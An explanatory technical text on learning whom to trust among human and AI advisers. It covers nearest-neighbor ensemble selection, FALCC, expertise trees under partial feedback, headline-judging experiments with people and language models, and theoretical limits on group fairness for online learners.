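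A well-known family of rules is KNORA, short for K-nearest oracles. KNORA-Eliminate gives a vote only to advisers who were right about every neighbor. If nobody was, the software can drop the most distant neighbor and try again. KNORA-Union gives each adviser one vote for every neighbor it was right about, as *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* (2022) explains. The two versions can disagree, as in this invented case with seven neighbors:

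| Adviser | Neighbors judged correctly | Opinion on the new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 7 | Ill |
| General practitioner | 5 | Healthy |
| Language model | 4 | Healthy |

KNORA-Eliminate uses only the cardiologist's vote and outputs "ill", while KNORA-Union outputs "healthy" by nine votes to seven. Some versions also give closer neighbors more weight.

### Minority patients with majority neighbors

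These rules help a minority patient only if the neighbors resemble that patient in the way that matters for the advisers' accuracy. Take advisers A and B from the earlier example. A is right about 95% of majority patients and 60% of minority patients, and B about 85% and 90%. The table shows how often each would have a perfect record on seven neighbors, and so qualify to vote under KNORA-Eliminate:

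| The seven neighbors | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All from the minority | 3% | 48% |
| All from the majority | 70% | 32% |
| Random patients, a tenth from the minority | 54% | 33% |

The rule strongly favors B if the neighbors are minority patients. But if the distance measure ignores group membership and everything related to it, the neighbors are effectively random patients, and the rule favors A. Nearly half of such neighborhoods contain no minority patients.

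Besides recording the group, the software has to scale each feature suitably, because the scales help determine which patients count as nearest. Suppose it measures distance using age in years and skin tone coded as 0 for light and 1 for dark. A dark-skinned patient is then at a distance of 1 from a light-skinned patient of the same age, but 2 from a dark-skinned patient two years older. If the hospital rescales age so that 100 years counts as 1, the second distance shrinks to 0.02, and the patient's nearest neighbors will mostly have dark skin.

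Irrelevant features can mask the relevant one even after rescaling. With sixty unrelated features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two random patients averages 10 and typically varies by about 1.5 in either direction. Being in different groups adds only 1.

The size of the neighborhood is just as important. Abels and colleagues tried a nearest-neighbor method for partial feedback that trains a learner such as EXP4 on a fixed percentage of past cases, those closest to the new one. Suppose this percentage is 10% and the minority makes up 2% of patients. Even with a perfect distance measure, minority patients would make up at most a fifth of the neighborhood. B has the better record only where minority patients make up more than a quarter, so the method would favor A for them however much data it collected. A neighborhood of 1% would solve that problem, but after 1,000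 patients it would contain only ten cases.

Small neighborhoods are also sensitive to wrong labels. Cruz and colleagues point out that dynamic selection tends to make mistakes when mislabeled cases lie close to the new case. Under KNORA-Eliminate, a single wrong label among the neighbors can disqualify the best adviser.

### Other evidence about whom to trust

The software can find similar past cases by comparing the advisers' answers instead of the patients' features, which avoids having to choose a measure of distance between patients. But this doesn't help with A and B, because their answers don't show which patients belong to the minority. If a tenth of patients do, and the advisers' errors are independent, A is right in about 64% of all disagreements. The software would therefore usually follow A, even though B is right in 86% of disagreements about minority patients.

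Another approach combines several kinds of evidence about each adviser. Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018), in *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection*, trained a small neural network to predict whether an adviser would be right about a new case. The network's inputs included the adviser's record on the seven nearest neighbors, its record on cases with similar patterns of answers, and its confidence. The advisers were ten simple classifiers, and those that the network predicted would be right voted on the case.

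Selection was less accurate on each of the eleven datasets when the network had learned from a different dataset. Accuracy fell from 69% to 59% on a dataset about liver disorders, and from 80% to 53% on one about sonar signals. A hospital therefore can't assume that a rule for trusting advisers on heart problems will work for skin problems, even if both involve the same kinds of evidence.

### Choosing an adviser for each group within a cluster

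Another remedy is to change the distance measure so that neighborhoods contain a fair share of each group. *On Disentangled and Locally Fair Representations* (Gurovich, Benaim and Wolf, 2022) does this for decisions about people, such as hiring. Its method describes each person by a list of numbers, learned so that the people with the most similar lists are balanced by race or another sensitive attribute.

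Balancing the groups alone could worsen the choice between advisers. In a neighborhood with equal numbers from each group, A is right 77.5% of the time and B 87.5%. Software that used one record for the whole neighborhood would follow B for everybody, and overall accuracy would fall from 91.5% to 85.5%. To avoid this, the software needs a separate record for each group.

FALCC, which Lässig and Herschel (2024) introduced in *FALCC*, keeps such records. Zaiser (2024) explains the steps in *Entwicklung eines interaktiven Systems für das FALCC Framework*, a bachelor's thesis on building an interface for the system. FALCC first trains several models and lists every way of assigning one model to each group. Three models and two groups give nine combinations, and five models and four groups give 625.

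It then sorts a second set of past cases into clusters of similar people. Before clustering, it can remove or give less weight to features that correlate strongly with group membership, as height does with sex. Otherwise the clusters might largely reproduce the groups, leaving few similar people from different groups to compare.

For each cluster, FALCC keeps the combination with the lowest value of

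λ × inaccuracy + (1 − λ) × unfairness,

where inaccuracy is the share of wrong answers and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it counts. The user chooses the measure of unfairness. One option compares the share of ill people whom the system recognizes in each group with the share it recognizes overall, and averages the differences. Here are the scores for A and B with λ = 0.5, in a cluster where a tenth of people belong to the minority, illness is equally common in both groups, and each adviser is equally accurate on ill and healthy people:

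| Majority's adviser | Minority's adviser | Inaccuracy | Unfairness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 5.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| B | B | 14.5% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| A | A | 8.5% | 17.5% | 13.0% |
| B | A | 17.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

FALCC would choose the first combination. If λ were 0, only differences between groups would count, so the first two rows would tie even though the second makes nearly three times as many mistakes.

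When a new person arrives, the software finds the nearest cluster, looks up its stored combination, and uses the model assigned to that person's group. This is fast because the comparisons happen in advance. Zaiser describes the results as fast and fair in many applications but notes that perfect fairness isn't guaranteed.

More clusters make the choice more local but leave fewer cases in each. Suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 past patients into twenty equal clusters. If a tenth of the patients belong to the minority, each cluster contains about five minority patients. A will do at least as well as B on those five about a fifth of the time by chance.

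FALCC also requires the correct answer for every past case. A platform that records only the outcome of the treatment it chose can't calculate these scores directly. The clusters group patients by similarity, but similar patients may need different advisers.

### How an expertise tree chooses whom to trust

The expertise tree developed by Abels and colleagues learns regions from partial feedback, and draws a boundary only where separate learning is expected to improve outcomes. The upper layer is a decision tree that sorts cases using the expertise context z, the features that the system can observe. The lower layer has a separate learner in each leaf, or final branch, that determines how to act on the advice.

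When a patient arrives, the system follows the branches to a leaf, for example "65 and over, female". The learner in that leaf turns the advisers' scores into a probability for each treatment. The system draws a treatment at random using these probabilities and observes the outcome. It stores the advice, the treatment and its probability, the outcome and the patient's context.

The leaf learner can be EXP4 or another method that works with partial feedback. In their experiments, the researchers used their own method, Meta-CMAB, which combines advice without regard to regions. The learner receives only the advice as input, so it has to learn how to use that advice in its own region, but not which symptoms call for which treatment.

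The simpler method described earlier, which follows one adviser at a time, can also learn regions, but it cannot do better in any region than the best adviser there. A leaf of an expertise tree can combine the advice of all the advisers, and it learns about all of them from each outcome.

To decide whether to split a region, the system needs to estimate how well another way of acting on the advice would have worked on the same past patients. For each patient, it calculates

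(new policy's probability of choosing the treatment given) × outcome / (probability with which the system chose it),

and averages the results.

Suppose that for each of 100 patients the system chose treatment 1 with a probability of 90% and treatment 2 with a probability of 10%. Ninety patients got treatment 1, which worked for 54 of them, and ten got treatment 2, which worked for eight. To estimate how many of the 100 patients each treatment would have worked for if the system had always chosen it, we divide its successes by the probability of choosing it. This gives 54/0.9 = 60 for treatment 1 and 8/0.1 = 80 for treatment 2.

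As in EXP4, dividing by the probability makes the estimate right on average but noisy. In this example, the estimated success rate for treatment 2 has a standard error of 27 percentage points, more than the 20-point difference between the treatments. Two more successes with treatment 2 would have raised the estimate from 80% to 100%. A small region has few outcomes, so its estimates are especially unreliable.

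For each feature in z, the system tries a fixed number of thresholds, such as ages 20, 40, 60 and 80. For each one, it trains one learner on the patients below the threshold and another on the rest. It then finds the split whose two learners have the highest estimated total reward, and makes that split only if the total is higher than the current learner's.

Suppose, for example, that the single learner in a region with 1,000 patients has an estimated success rate of 70%, or 700 successes. Splitting the region at age 65 would assign one learner to the 800 younger patients, with an estimated success rate of 70%, and another to the 200 older patients, with an estimated rate of 78%. Together they would have 560 + 156 = 716 successes, so the system makes the split. It then tests further splits on each side and stops when none raises the total.

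Using a few fixed thresholds saves time but can miss a small region. For example, if the age thresholds are set every ten years up to 90, no split can separate patients over 95 from those aged 90 to 95.

### The full tree and the incremental tree

Abels and colleagues describe two versions. The full version updates the whole path from the root for every new case and can revise earlier splits. The incremental version updates only the leaf that the case belongs to, which takes less computation, but it cannot undo an unlucky split.

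Building a full tree of depth h, with g context features and κ thresholds per feature, requires a number of learners proportional to 2ʰgκ. Each case then requires hgκ updates, compared with an average of about gκ in the incremental version. For a tree with six levels, 64 leaves, five features and ten thresholds per feature, these formulas give 3,200 learners for the full tree and 300 updates per case, compared with about 50 for the incremental version.

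In tests, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of features and logarithmically with the number of regions. The researchers consider the method too slow for some time-sensitive decisions but fast enough when people give the advice, since a doctor, for example, takes longer to form an opinion than the computation takes to run.

### When a split is worth its cost

A split lets the system treat two regions differently, but each new learner has fewer cases and must explore separately. Abels and colleagues derive the point at which the benefit outweighs these drawbacks.

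Let p be the share of cases on one side of the split. Let V be the best average reward that any single policy can achieve across all the cases, and let V₁ and V₂ be the best achievable on each side. Over T cases, one learner has an expected total reward of

VT − R(T),

where R(T) is its total regret, the reward it loses while learning. Two learners have

pV₁T − R(pT) + (1 − p)V₂T − R((1 − p)T).

Write Δ for pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂ − V, the average gain per case from using the best policy on each side. Subtracting the first total from the second gives the expected improvement:

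ΔT − [R(pT) + R((1 − p)T) − R(T)].

For many learners, regret grows with the square root of the number of cases, so R(T) = c√T for some constant c. The regrets on the two sides are then √p R(T) and √(1 − p) R(T), and a split is worthwhile only if

Δ > (√p + √(1 − p) − 1) × R(T)/T.

If the same policy is best on both sides, Δ is 0 and the split can only do harm. Splitting such a region in half raises regret by 41%. The right-hand side shrinks as T grows, so a split that is harmful with few patients can become worthwhile with more. More advisers or more treatments usually increase R(T), and therefore the gain needed to justify a split.

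For A and B, the best single policy is to follow A, as long as the minority is less than a quarter of patients. A split allows the system to use B for minority patients, which makes each of them 30 percentage points more likely to get the right decision. Averaged over everyone, the gain is 0.3p. Solving the condition for T with R(T) = c√T gives:

| Minority share | Average gain Δ | √p + √(1 − p) − 1 | Patients needed | Minority patients among them |
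|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.030 | 0.265 | 78c² | 7.8c² |
| 2% | 0.006 | 0.131 | 479c² | 9.6c² |

The number of minority patients needed is about the same in both rows and never exceeds 11.1c², however small the group. But that many patients take longer to arrive when the group is smaller, so the total wait is six times as long in the second row.

EXP4's guarantee gives a rough value for c, about 3.9 with the two treatments and three strategies in the earlier example. A split then becomes worthwhile after about 1,190 patients if the minority is 10%, and 7,290 if it is 2%. A platform that treats ten patients a day would need about four months in the first case and two years in the second. These figures are only illustrations, because the guarantee is an upper limit on regret and a real learner may do better. The tree also relies on noisy estimates of reward instead of calculating Δ, so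 it may split earlier or later than the formula implies.

Following A for all minority patients during these waits would cause about 36 extra errors in the first case and 44 in the second. The smaller group has roughly as many extra errors as the larger one, but they are spread over a much longer period.

If the hospital already knows which feature matters, it can give each group its own learner from the start. Exploration still adds regret, and it adds more if the hospital is wrong about the feature. With m regions of equal size, total regret is √m times that of a single learner, so 64 regions lead to eight times the regret even if the boundaries are exactly right.

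### Simulations with up to 64 regions

Abels and colleagues tested their algorithms on more than forty public classification datasets, on subjects from mushrooms to credit cards. They turned each dataset into a problem with partial feedback, in which the system chose one label for each case and received a reward of 1 if the label was right and 0 otherwise.

The researchers used either 4 or 32 artificial advisers. Two features of the expertise context determined where each adviser was reliable, and any other features were irrelevant. The researchers divided the possible values of these two features into 1, 4, 16 or 64 regions. In each region, they randomly made each adviser either honest or deliberately misleading. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, so with 64 regions, each region had only about 16 cases. The results are averages over 100 runs.

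One comparison algorithm, called Oracle, was given the true regions but still had to learn how to use the advice in each one. Its rewards also fell as the number of regions grew, because each of its learners had fewer cases to learn from. The gap between Oracle and another algorithm therefore shows how much reward that algorithm lost because it was not given the boundaries.

Expertise trees did best among the algorithms that had to find the regions themselves. They fell further behind Oracle when there were more regions, since finding many regions takes several good splits in a row. They also fell further behind when the context contained more distracting features, because some of these correlated with the advisers' accuracy by chance. The distracting features hurt the incremental tree more, because it couldn't undo the splits they caused.

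The nearest-neighbor method used either the closest 10% or the closest 1% of past cases. The 1% version improved relative to the 10% version as the number of regions rose towards 64, as expected if a neighborhood works best when it is about the size of a region. Both got worse when the context included distracting features, even with few regions. The method that followed one adviser per region also fell behind, partly because it learned about only one adviser at a time.

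When there was only one region, weighting advisers by region could not help. The full tree found no useful splits, so it earned almost the same reward as Meta-CMAB, the method that ignores regions. The incremental tree and the nearest-neighbor methods, especially the 1% version, did somewhat worse when there were many distracting features. With more than one region, Meta-CMAB failed to learn.

These results show that a tree can find regions of expertise from partial feedback when such regions exist and the context includes the right features, but not how often real advisers' accuracy follows such boundaries. The next section describes tests with people judging headlines, which begin to address that question.

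The results are also average rewards, so we can't tell from them whether errors became more equal between groups. The experiments also didn't include a small minority and a large majority. Each adviser was as likely to be honest in one region as in another, so a large group couldn't consistently lead the system to favour advisers who were bad for a small one. In the example with A and B, ignoring regions still gives the right decision for 91.5% of patients, so there is much less reward to gain from identifying the minority.

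### Small groups and the total reward

A split has to raise the total reward, and a small group contributes little to that total. If a platform with a 2% minority treats only 5,000 patients before its advisers change, it may never reach the 7,290 patients in the calculation above. Its 100 minority patients would then get A's advice throughout, which would lead to about 30 more errors than B's advice.

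Most of this delay comes from the lack of data, not from the preference for a high total. Suppose the reward lost to the single learner's exploration is spread evenly over all patients. If minority patients make up 2% of the total, they would benefit from their own learner after 8.2c² of them had arrived. Total reward would increase slightly later, after 9.6c², because majority patients lose a little when their learner no longer has the minority's data. For a 10% minority, the two thresholds are further apart, at 5.2c² and 7.8c². Splitting much earlier would hurt the minority too, since its new learner would have almost no data.

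The rule can also accept a split that lowers a small group's success rate. Suppose a single learner succeeds with 648 of 900 majority patients and 60 of 100 minority patients, a total of 708. Separate learners succeed with 666 and 50, a total of 716. The split passes the test, although the minority's success rate has fallen from 60% to 50%. This could happen if the minority's learner has too few cases to learn from, and the rule would not detect it because it does not compare each group's results before and after the split.

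The tree considers one split at a time, so it can also miss regions of any size that are defined by a combination of features, such as the older women and younger men in the earlier audit example.

A system can select advisers for fairness as well as accuracy. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) does this with Thompson sampling, which picks each adviser about as often as that adviser is likely to be the best one, given the results so far. The best adviser is the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness between groups. The method also allows for outcomes that arrive late. In tests with classifiers, language models and human labelers, it had substantially lower regret than the methods it was compared with.

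However, this approach selects the single adviser with the best balance. With the scores in the FALCC example, it would select B (8.5%) over A (13.0%). Minority patients would get the right decision 90% of the time instead of 60%, but for majority patients the rate would fall from 95% to 85%. Using A for majority patients and B for minority patients scores 4.0%, but that requires a system that can choose a different adviser for each group.

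## Experiments with human and language-model advisers judging headlines

In *Mitigating Biases in Collective Decision-Making*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge news headlines to look for regions of expertise among real advisers. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) then gave the same headlines to language models.

### Real and altered headlines

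The researchers collected 120 real headlines that reported a better outcome for one group of people than for another. One, for example, reported that men were more likely than women to feel financially better off than a year earlier. The researchers made an altered version of each headline by swapping the groups. Equal numbers of headlines were about gender, age and ethnicity.

Two hundred people recruited online each rated 48 headlines for how likely they were to be real, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which gave 9,600 ratings. Half of the headlines each person saw had been altered, but the participants did not know this. The median participant finished in nine minutes, or about 11 seconds per headline.

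The five ratings count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the rating and the truth, so someone who always answers "undecided" scores 0.5. Most people scored only slightly higher. On headlines about gender, men scored 0.524 and women 0.554. On headlines about age, people under 35 scored 0.535 and older people 0.511. Both differences were statistically significant but small. A gap of 0.03 is equivalent to moving about one answer in eight by one step on the scale.

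Men and women did about equally well on headlines about age and ethnicity. Accuracy did not differ significantly between white and non-white participants on any kind of headline, and the estimated differences were at most 0.013. This is limited evidence of equality because the p-values were at least 0.384, so for a difference of 0.013 the 95% confidence interval would include gaps of 0.04, larger than the gap between men and women. The comparison also treats all 78 non-white participants as one group.

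The subject of the headline affected accuracy more than who was judging it. Participants tended to believe headlines about age, whether real or altered, and to doubt headlines about ethnicity. This pattern persisted when the researchers changed which characteristic a headline was about, so it seems to depend on the groups named rather than the particular stories. Participants also made more mistakes on real headlines with bad news for white people and on altered ones with good news for them.

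### One set of weights or several

To test whether these differences matter for combining advice, the researchers drew random groups of 2 to 36 people who had rated the same headlines. For each decision, an algorithm combined the group's ratings to pick out a headline as real, then received feedback on whether it was. Two of the four rules they compared for combining ratings were a vote weighted by each person's stated confidence and EXP4, which gradually settles on the most successful person.

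The third was Meta-CMAB, which Abels and colleagues introduced in 2021. It estimates how likely a headline is to be real as

w₁ × (first person's rating) + w₂ × (second person's rating) + …

and chooses the weights that minimize

Σ (truth − estimate)² + λ Σ wₙ²,

where the first sum runs over past headlines and λ discourages large weights. Someone who is usually wrong can get a negative weight, so that their belief in a headline counts against it. Two people who always agree split the weight that one of them would have had. The method also explores more when people agree or disagree in unusual patterns, because it has little evidence about what those patterns mean.

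EXP4 can do no better than the best person in the group, while Meta-CMAB can match the best weighted sum of the group's advice. The fourth rule, the expertise tree, can learn a separate set of weights for each category.

Meta-CMAB and the tree were significantly more accurate than the vote and EXP4. In groups of 36, Meta-CMAB began to beat the group's best member after 42 headlines, and the tree did so after 24. Over the whole run, the tree beat the best member in 45% of these groups and Meta-CMAB in 30%. In large groups, the tree usually learned separate weights for all three categories. This suggests that whom to trust depended on the category, although the benefit appeared only when there were enough people to choose from.

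The vote did badly partly because people's confidence poorly predicted their accuracy. Their most confident ratings were 60.6% accurate, compared with 54.2% for less confident ones.

Choosing advisers from different demographic groups did not help. Individual women were slightly more accurate than individual men, but the average of all the women's ratings was no better than the average of all the men's, because the women's ratings were more alike (the correlation between members' ratings was 0.220 among women and 0.178 among men). Mixed groups, with a correlation of 0.194, were no better either.

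### Whether error depended on the category

Abels and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of how far each rule's combined rating was from the truth. Here they used a simple average in place of the vote. Adding up the model's coefficients gives these errors, where 0.5 is what "undecided" would score:

| Rule | Age, altered | Age, real | Ethnicity, altered | Ethnicity, real | Gender, altered | Gender, real | Average |
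|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| EXP4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Meta-CMAB | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Expertise tree | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Some differences between kinds of headline were statistically significant for the simple average and Meta-CMAB, but none were for the tree. The researchers conclude that the tree effectively reduced individual biases.

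EXP4 also showed no significant differences, even though its errors range from 0.29 to 0.54, the widest spread in the table. Among altered headlines, the error was 0.088 lower for ethnicity than for age with EXP4 and 0.087 lower with Meta-CMAB. Although these differences are almost the same size, only the one for Meta-CMAB was significant (p = 0.021, against 0.120 for EXP4), because EXP4's results were noisier.

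The tree's errors are both lower and closer together, ranging from 0.25 to 0.32, which is the better evidence for it. But the 95% interval for the same comparison between ethnicity and age runs from 0.118 lower to 0.012 higher, so the gap could still be sizeable.

The tree also removed many mistakes that fit a stereotype. For 19 of the 120 pairs of headlines, the average participant believed the altered version and doubted the real one. This happened for 8 pairs with Meta-CMAB and 4 with the tree. The tree got both versions right for 97 pairs, compared with 52 for the simple average.

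### Eighteen language models

Abels and Lenaerts gave the headlines to 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger models have replaced them. The models identified 61% of headlines correctly on average, compared with 55% for the average person. GPT-4o did best, with 72%. The comparison favors the models, because each prompt included four other headlines from the same category with the right answers, while the human participants saw no examples. The models may also have seen some of the real headlines in training.

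To measure bias, the researchers compared how readily a model believed good news about different groups. For ethnicity,

bias = average rating of headlines where white people do better − average rating of headlines where Black people do better.

Bias is the difference between a judge's average rating of headlines in which white people do better and its average rating of those in which Black people do better, calculated separately for real and altered headlines. If a model gives real headlines an average of 0.70 when white people do better and 0.46 when Black people do, its bias on real headlines is 0.24. A judge who always knows the truth has a bias of zero, because they rate every real headline 1 and every altered one 0.

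On real headlines, all 18 models leaned the same way, with biases from 0.06 to 0.33, compared with 0.17 for people. Some of this bias may reflect accurate general knowledge, since white Americans do better than Black Americans on many measures of income and health. But the researchers had balanced the headlines, so relying on that knowledge led to mistakes whenever a real headline went against the trend.

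Averaging ratings could not remove this bias, because an averaged rating is as biased as the models are on average. Biases cancel only when some models are biased in the opposite direction. The 18 models had an average bias of 0.24, and the averaged ratings of groups of eight models had the same bias. Averaging can even make a bias easier to detect, because it removes noise and keeps what the models have in common. On altered headlines about gender, only a minority of the models had a significant bias, but the models' average rating significantly favored women.

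### How similar the errors were

The researchers measured similarity with the Q-statistic. For two advisers who judge the same headlines,

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁)/(N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁),

where N₁₁ is the number both get right, N₀₀ the number both get wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ the numbers that only the first or only the second gets right. As Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) explain in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Q runs from −1 to 1 and is expected to be 0 for independent advisers. Here are three invented pairs of advisers who each judge 60 of 100 headlines correctly:

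| Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 48 | 16 | 0 |
| 41 | 38 | 21 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0.88 |

The average Q was 0.387 between people, close to the value in the second row, and 0.855 between models, close to the value in the third. In mixed groups it was 0.548.

Counting how often two advisers agree would be misleading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of cases by chance. Q is 0 for such a pair, but it can also mislead. If one adviser gets 70 headlines right and the other gets 50 of those 70 and no others, Q is 1, although they differ on 20 headlines. Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments raised doubts about whether measures like this help much in choosing members for a group.

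Forecasting shows a similar contrast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors.

### Local weights and mixed crowds

Abels and Lenaerts then formed groups of models, people, or both. Some groups contained randomly chosen models and others the models with the highest scores on a general knowledge benchmark. This time the researchers learned the weights from some headlines and tested them on others, instead of learning one decision at a time. These are the percentages of headlines that groups of eight judged correctly:

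| Group | Simple average | One set of weights | Weights by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random models | 65.2 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Selected models | 65.4 | 73.8 | 75.2 |
| People | 61.1 | 67.1 | 74.9 |
| People and random models | 64.1 | 70.4 | 77.7 |
| People and selected models | 67.8 | 77.2 | 81.3 |

Two effects contribute to the 81.3% in the last row. With a single set of weights, replacing some of the selected models with people raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.2%. Using separate weights for each category added another 4.1 points in these mixed groups. Separate weights added 7.8 points for people, but only 1.4 points for selected models and none for random models. Giving models different weights in each category can't help much if they all do badly on the same headlines.

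The gain in the last row varied by category. Separate weights raised accuracy from 72.5% to 81.5% on headlines about age and from 83% to 87.5% on those about gender, but accuracy on headlines about ethnicity fell from 76% to 75%. The gap between the best and worst categories therefore grew from 10.5 to 12.5 points, even though average accuracy improved.

Bias on headlines about ethnicity did fall, as the figures for real headlines show:

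| Group | Simple average | One set of weights | Weights by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random models | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Selected models | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| People | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| People and selected models | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

In the mixed groups, separate weights made the mistakes about ethnicity less one-sided but not rarer. Abels and Lenaerts describe these groups as having no significant bias, but with 40 real headlines about ethnicity, the test compares only about 20 headlines with 20 others. If a group's ratings typically vary by 0.25 from headline to headline, only a bias of about 0.16 or more would be significant. The remaining bias of 0.04 is small, but the test could have missed one several times larger.

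Small samples also limit the accuracy results. Each person rated only 16 headlines per category, so the separate weights are based on little evidence about any one person. With 240 headlines in total, a difference of one or two points between rows or columns could easily be due to chance.

### Related results since then

Nobody seems to have repeated either headline experiment with newer models, but other studies are relevant to the explanation. Zöller and colleagues found that mixed groups of physicians and language models diagnosed written cases better than groups of only physicians or only models, which they attributed to physicians and models making different kinds of errors. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), weighted voting among groups of people who had read a debate raised their accuracy from 45.8%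 to 65.3%, but no way of combining models significantly improved on the models' initial answers.

Combining models can still reduce bias when the models have different biases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (2026), combining three different models while also varying other settings cut the average bias by 37.0% in sentiment ratings and 34.6% in toxicity ratings.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a simple way to combine people and models on ten datasets, including news headlines, medical images and predictions of rearrest. A person and a model judge each case separately, and a second person decides the cases where they disagree. On every dataset, this was more accurate than showing the model's advice to one person, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

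However, separate judgments were more accurate than advice only when the model was right, by 10.4 points. When it was wrong, they were 11.9 points less accurate. The model was right 77% of the time overall. If these differences were the same for every group of cases, separate judgments would be less accurate than advice for any group on which the model is right less than about 53% of the time.

### From headlines to decisions about people

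Misjudging a headline about an ethnic group is different from making a wrong decision about a member of that group. False stories can harm the people they describe, but neither headline experiment measured this harm. The experiments also did not test whether weighting advisers differently for different groups makes decisions about patients or job applicants fairer.

A hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* is closer to such decisions. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of these applicants were presumably poor matches for the job, but any mistake the models shared would have affected the same applicant at multiple firms.

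The headline experiments also made learning easier for the algorithms than it often is in practice. The researchers knew which headlines they had altered, so the algorithms could learn from the correct answers immediately. A social media platform may wait days for a fact-check, and a hospital gets only partial feedback. The participants were members of the public from English-speaking countries who judged each headline in seconds. Professional fact-checkers who can look things up may have different strengths.

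The system was given each headline's category, and the three categories were equally common. It did not have to discover an unrecorded characteristic or determine whether a group with 2% of the cases should have its own weights.

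## Guarantees for every group, including groups that overlap

In the main experiments, the expertise tree's errors were similar across categories, but nothing in its design ensures this. Other algorithms come with a proof that covers every group on a given list. It is not obvious what such a proof can guarantee, because a system can treat groups unequally even when none of its advisers does.

### Combining fair advisers unfairly

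Blum and colleagues study advisers whose error rates are the same in every group. Suppose a clinic sees 8,000 patients, half from each of two groups, and half of each group is ill. One adviser always answers "healthy". The other is wrong about a quarter of patients, whatever their group and whether or not they are ill. The groups differ only in the order in which ill and healthy patients arrive:

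| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 patients | 1,000 ill, 1,000 healthy | 2,000 healthy |
| Last 4,000 patients | 1,000 ill, 1,000 healthy | 2,000 ill |
| Ill patients missed early | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ill patients missed late | 250 | 500 |
| False negative rate | 62.5% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 0% |

Among the first 4,000 patients, the adviser who always answers "healthy" makes 1,000 mistakes. Blum and colleagues set the other adviser's error rate slightly above a quarter, so "healthy" is the slightly better choice. A system with low regret has to follow it almost every time, and so misses nearly every ill patient in group A. Among the last 4,000, "healthy" would be wrong 3,000 times. The system has to switch quickly to the other adviser, and then misses about a quarter of the ill patients in each group. Group A's overall false negative rate is about 62.5%, the average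 of 100% and 25%, while group B's is about 25%.

In total, the system makes about 2,000 mistakes, as many as the better adviser would have made, so its regret is low. But 1,500 of those mistakes are in group A. Using the second adviser more often at the start would not be safe, because the later patients might all be healthy. The adviser who always answers "healthy" would then make no more mistakes, and the system could never make up for its early ones. If patients arrived in random order, the system would soon identify the better adviser and follow it for everyone, and the problem would disappear.

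This system ignores group membership, but Blum and colleagues prove that taking membership into account does not solve the problem. In their second construction, one adviser always answers "healthy" and the other always answers "ill". Early on, a minority patient is ill only if the system had about a 99% chance of answering "healthy". If the system was more likely than that to answer "ill", the patient is healthy and an "ill" answer is a needless error. A system with low regret therefore misses about 99% of the minority's ill patients. Later, all majority patients are ill and all minority patients are healthy. If the minority is a tenth of patients, a system with low regret misses at most about 56% of the majority's ill patients.

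The theorem shows that no algorithm can guarantee both low regret and equalized odds for every possible sequence. It doesn't show how large the gap will be in practice, where the order in which patients arrive at a clinic doesn't depend on the clinic's software.

### A separate learner for each group

Equalized error rates, the standard that compares only overall error, are easier to preserve. Blum and colleagues run a separate copy of multiplicative weights, the method that lowers an adviser's weight after each mistake, for each group. This works because multiplicative weights does about as well as the best single adviser, and not much better. Suppose there are two advisers, each mistake costs an adviser 1% of its weight, and the best adviser makes m mistakes in a group. The system's expected number of mistakes then lies between

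0.96m and 1.01m + 69.

If the best adviser is wrong for 25% of 10,000 patients, the system is wrong for between 24% and 26% of them. If each adviser is as accurate in one group as in the other, the best adviser has the same error rate in both, so the system's error rates in the two groups are close. But in a group of only 1,000 patients, the system's error rate can be anywhere from 24% to 32%.

In the clinic example, group A's learner would settle on the second adviser and make about 1,000 mistakes. Group B's learner would follow "healthy" through the first half without a mistake. In the second half, it would keep following that adviser for about 667 patients, until the adviser's lead wore off, and would miss all of them. It would then miss a quarter of the remaining 1,333, for a total of about 1,000 mistakes. Both groups would have an error rate of 25%, but the system would miss 50% of ill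 patients in group B and 25% in group A.

A single shared learner can't even guarantee equal error rates. Suppose patients arrive in four equally long stretches, alternating between groups A and B, and in each stretch one of two advisers is always right and the other always wrong. The first adviser is right in the first and last stretches, and the second in the middle two. Each adviser is therefore wrong about half of each group. But the learner comes to trust whichever adviser is right about group A, and each time group B arrives, the other adviser becomes the right one. The learner's error rate approaches 0% for group A and 100% for group B.

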